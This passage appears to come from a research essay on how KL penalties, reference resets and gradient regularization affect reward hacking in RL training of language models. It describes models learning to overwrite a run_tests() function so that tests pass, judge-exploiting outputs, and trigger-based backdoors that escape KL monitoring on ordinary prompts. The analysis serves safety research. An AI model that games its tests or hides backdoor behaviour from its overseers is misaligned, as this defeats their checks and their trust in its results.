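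Without a KL penalty, 95% of responses to the training prompt were either correct or exploits, with the exploit replacing most of the failures. We would expect roughly this from the ratio property, with honest solutions on problems the model could already solve and exploits on the rest. Telling the model not to cheat didn't help.

The KL penalty eliminated the exploit, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model under all four main test prompts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty worked largely by preventing useful change. The evidence that it limited accuracy gains is weaker than the evidence that it stopped the exploit. Each method had three runs, and under the training prompt, accuracy without the penalty had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across runs, more than the 4.7-point difference between the two methods. With no system prompt, ordinary GRPO didn't improve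 accuracy, so there was no gain for the penalty to prevent.

The result is also surprising because the best policy at this setting would pass almost every time. Zhao and colleagues report a penalty weight of 0.05, and passing adds 3 points to the reward, so the best policy would multiply the odds of passing by e⁶⁰. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses, but for a pass-or-fail reward the rescaled gap between passing and failing is at least 2, which still gives a factor of e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. Yet 59% of the penalized model's responses were neither correct nor exploits, so the penalized runs must have ended far from the optimum. Perhaps the model stayed so close to its old behavior that it rarely tried the exploit. A longer run or a different learning rate might have led it to the exploit.

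Zhao and colleagues don't report the KL of any run, so we can't say how many nats the exploit required. If its base rate was 1 in 10,000, reaching 49.8% would take at least 3.9 nats per response, so a budget of 10 nats would not have prevented it.

#### Measuring KL under a different prompt

The method that did best, persona-preserving regularization, is also a KL penalty, with the same weight of 0.05. It applies to responses the model writes with no system prompt, while the rewards come from responses under the programmer prompt. The model can therefore change under the programmer prompt while staying close to its original behavior without one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this discourages the exploit across prompts, so reinforcement learning has fewer chances to sample and reinforce it.

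The method didn't require careful tuning. With weights from 0.01 to 1, the exploit rate stayed at or below 0.7%, except under a prompt that described the loophole and encouraged its use. With that prompt, the rate was 7.6% at the lowest weight and fell as the weight rose. Larger weights mostly reduced accuracy.

Inoculation prompting, the other alternative they tested, trains the model under that same encouraging prompt, in the hope that the model will associate cheating with permission. It only partly reduced exploits. With no system prompt, its results averaged 23.3% but varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points.

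Keeping KL small under one prompt doesn't guarantee that it stays small under another. Zhao and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on examples of cheating under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Without regularization, the model cheated in 69.0% of responses under that prompt and 69.5% under others. With a KL term that preserved its behavior when there was no system prompt, it cheated in 74.2% of responses under the training prompt and 10.7% under others.

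The method also produced deliberate backdoors, in which a model misbehaves only after a trigger such as a particular code string. Four models trained with the KL term gave misaligned answers 60% to 69% of the time when the trigger was present and 2% to 5% of the time on other prompts. A developer who measured KL only on ordinary prompts would see little sign of the backdoor, as in the file-format example.

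### Resetting the reference and avoiding sharp peaks

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, February 2026) compared KL penalties with two alternatives. One, called reference resets, keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one.

In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. If training reaches the optimum in every round, each round multiplies every response's probability by exp(R/β). After i rounds, the policy is the best one for a fixed reference and a penalty of β/i. Ten rounds with a beta of 0.5 end at the same policy as one round with a beta of 0.05.

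In practice, resets did better than any fixed penalty the researchers tried. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and measured true quality with a larger reward model, much as Gao and colleagues had done. With resets, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat human-written summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% with an ordinary penalty. Resets also helped two of the other three models, and the fourth did about equally well either way. Lowering beta without resets didn't produce the same improvement, so the result depended on the path of training as well as the optimum.

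Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to how sharply the reward changes around a policy. They assume that true quality changes gradually between similar responses, so a proxy that scores two similar responses very differently is probably wrong about one of them. When training continued after the reward had leveled off, the gradient shrank, the policy settled in a region where the reward was flatter, and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's responses.

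Their other alternative, gradient regularization, favors flat regions directly by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared size from the objective. It needs no KL penalty. They estimate the effect by moving the weights slightly along the gradient and measuring how much the gradient changes.

They tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The reward was either a rule-based check of the answer and its format or a score from a small language model that could see the correct answer. These are the accuracies of two Qwen 2.5 models on the test problems.

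| Training method | Rule-based check, 0.5B | Rule-based check, 1.5B | Model as judge, 0.5B | Model as judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based check, the KL penalty reduced accuracy in the smaller model and made almost no difference in the larger one. With the judge, the larger model ended up far worse than before training when it was trained without regularization, and the KL penalty prevented this collapse. The researchers saw models add excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags to exploit the judge. The usefulness of the KL penalty depended mostly on how easy the reward was to exploit.

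Gradient regularization gave the best accuracy in all four columns, but Ackermann and colleagues didn't test it on code. It might not help with an exploit like the one in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. An empty run_tests() function earns full reward with almost any surrounding program, so small changes to the response don't reduce the reward, and the exploit may well be a flat peak. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favor flat but wrong regions of a reward, although they didn't know of a reward that had them.

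He et al. keep the KL penalty but apply it selectively. They compare the proxy's ranking of each image with the rankings from two other reward models, and penalize only the images that the proxy ranks unusually high relative to the other two, about 10% of each batch. They also reset the reference model periodically. They report that this was enough to prevent reward hacking in image generation. A coding version would need a second check that the exploit doesn't also pass, such as a separate set of hidden tests.

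### Current practice

Several recent reports describe training without a KL penalty to a fixed reference policy. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a large open model for coding and agent tasks, reports removing the KL term from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement." *Terminal-RSI* also uses a version of PPO with no KL term. We would expect reward to rise faster without the penalty, given Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acted like early stopping.

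GLM-5's training limits a different kind of mismatch. Large training systems generate responses with one program and compute updates with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. GLM-5's updates exclude any token for which these probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. This keeps numerical errors out of the updates, but it doesn't limit how far the policy moves from where it started.

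The objective also clips updates when a token's probability under the new policy differs too much from its probability under the policy that generated it. The report describes the reasoning stage as entirely on-policy. If each batch is used for only one update, the two policies are the same when the update is computed, so the clipping has no effect. Clipping matters more in the agent stage, where long tasks run in parallel and some responses come from older versions of the model. There, the developers clip tokens according to how far their probabilities have moved since the model generated them.

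A limit on how far a policy can move from a recent version of itself can still allow a large total change. If each update makes an exploit 10% more likely, 200 updates make it about 190 million times more likely, even though each policy differs little from the one before.

*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin et al., 2026) describes an open method for training terminal agents with 2 to 27 billion parameters. It uses DPPO, a variant of GRPO that ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the generating policy and the policy being trained. The main text mentions no KL penalty to the starting model. DPPO measures the difference in probabilities with an approximation of total variation distance, which for a single token is roughly the change in its probability. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, it changes by only about 0.001 on this scale, even though it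 has increased a thousandfold. DPPO is therefore much less sensitive to changes in rare behavior than GLM-5's factor-of-two limit on the ratio.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes the objective Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2, which penalizes differences from the current policy and updates that reference as training goes on. This resembles the reference resets that Ackermann and colleagues tested and shares their weakness, since the optimum can move further away at every reset. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party research notes on the later K3, describes nine expert models trained by reinforcement learning for different domains and levels of effort. A single model then learns from them through on-policy distillation, in which it writes responses and the experts' probabilities provide the training signal.

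GLM-5 also ends with on-policy distillation, which reintroduces a form of KL. Each token's training signal is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Averaged over the student's responses, this signal equals the negative of the student's KL from the teacher. The teachers are the final checkpoints of earlier training stages, and they are used to recover skills that later stages have weakened. If a teacher learned an exploit during its training, keeping the student close to that teacher would preserve the exploit.

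### How reliable verifiable rewards are

Lambert has argued that verifiable rewards are less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models, which would make a KL penalty less necessary. The GSM8K results support his argument. Without regularization, the 1.5B model did well when a rule-based check scored its answers but collapsed when a model judged them. The rule-based reward still had a flaw. The smaller model, trained without regularization, focused too much on the points for correct formatting, though its accuracy rose from 3.0% to 52.1%.

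Code is a harder case than math, where the checker only reads an answer. The model's program often runs in the same environment as its tests, so it may be able to replace the testing function, as in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. Even without tampering, an incorrect program can pass if the tests are too weak.

Ivison, Lambert and colleagues found that weak tests can be common when they built 13,565 terminal tasks. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to review the tasks as originally generated. It flagged 76.4% for tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for giving away the answer in the starting files, then repaired what it could. These figures come from one model's review, and a model in training won't necessarily exploit a weak test.

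The repairs did improve the results, though. The researchers trained Qwen 3.5 9B on each version of the data. Its score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 49.4% to 59.8% with the original tasks and to 65.6% with the repaired ones. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, it scored 29.6% with the repaired tasks and 27.3% with the originals, a difference within the margin of error. Ivison and colleagues think the repairs helped by making the model less likely to take shortcuts, but they didn't report how often it did so.

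Repairing a test changes the reward for the exploit, which is the only term in the ratio formula that a KL penalty doesn't affect. On the hard problem with a beta of 0.05, exploits made up 99% of responses when they earned the same reward as honest solutions. If a repaired test gives the exploit no reward, the best policy solves the problem honestly 99.98% of the time, although training would still have to find an honest solution first.
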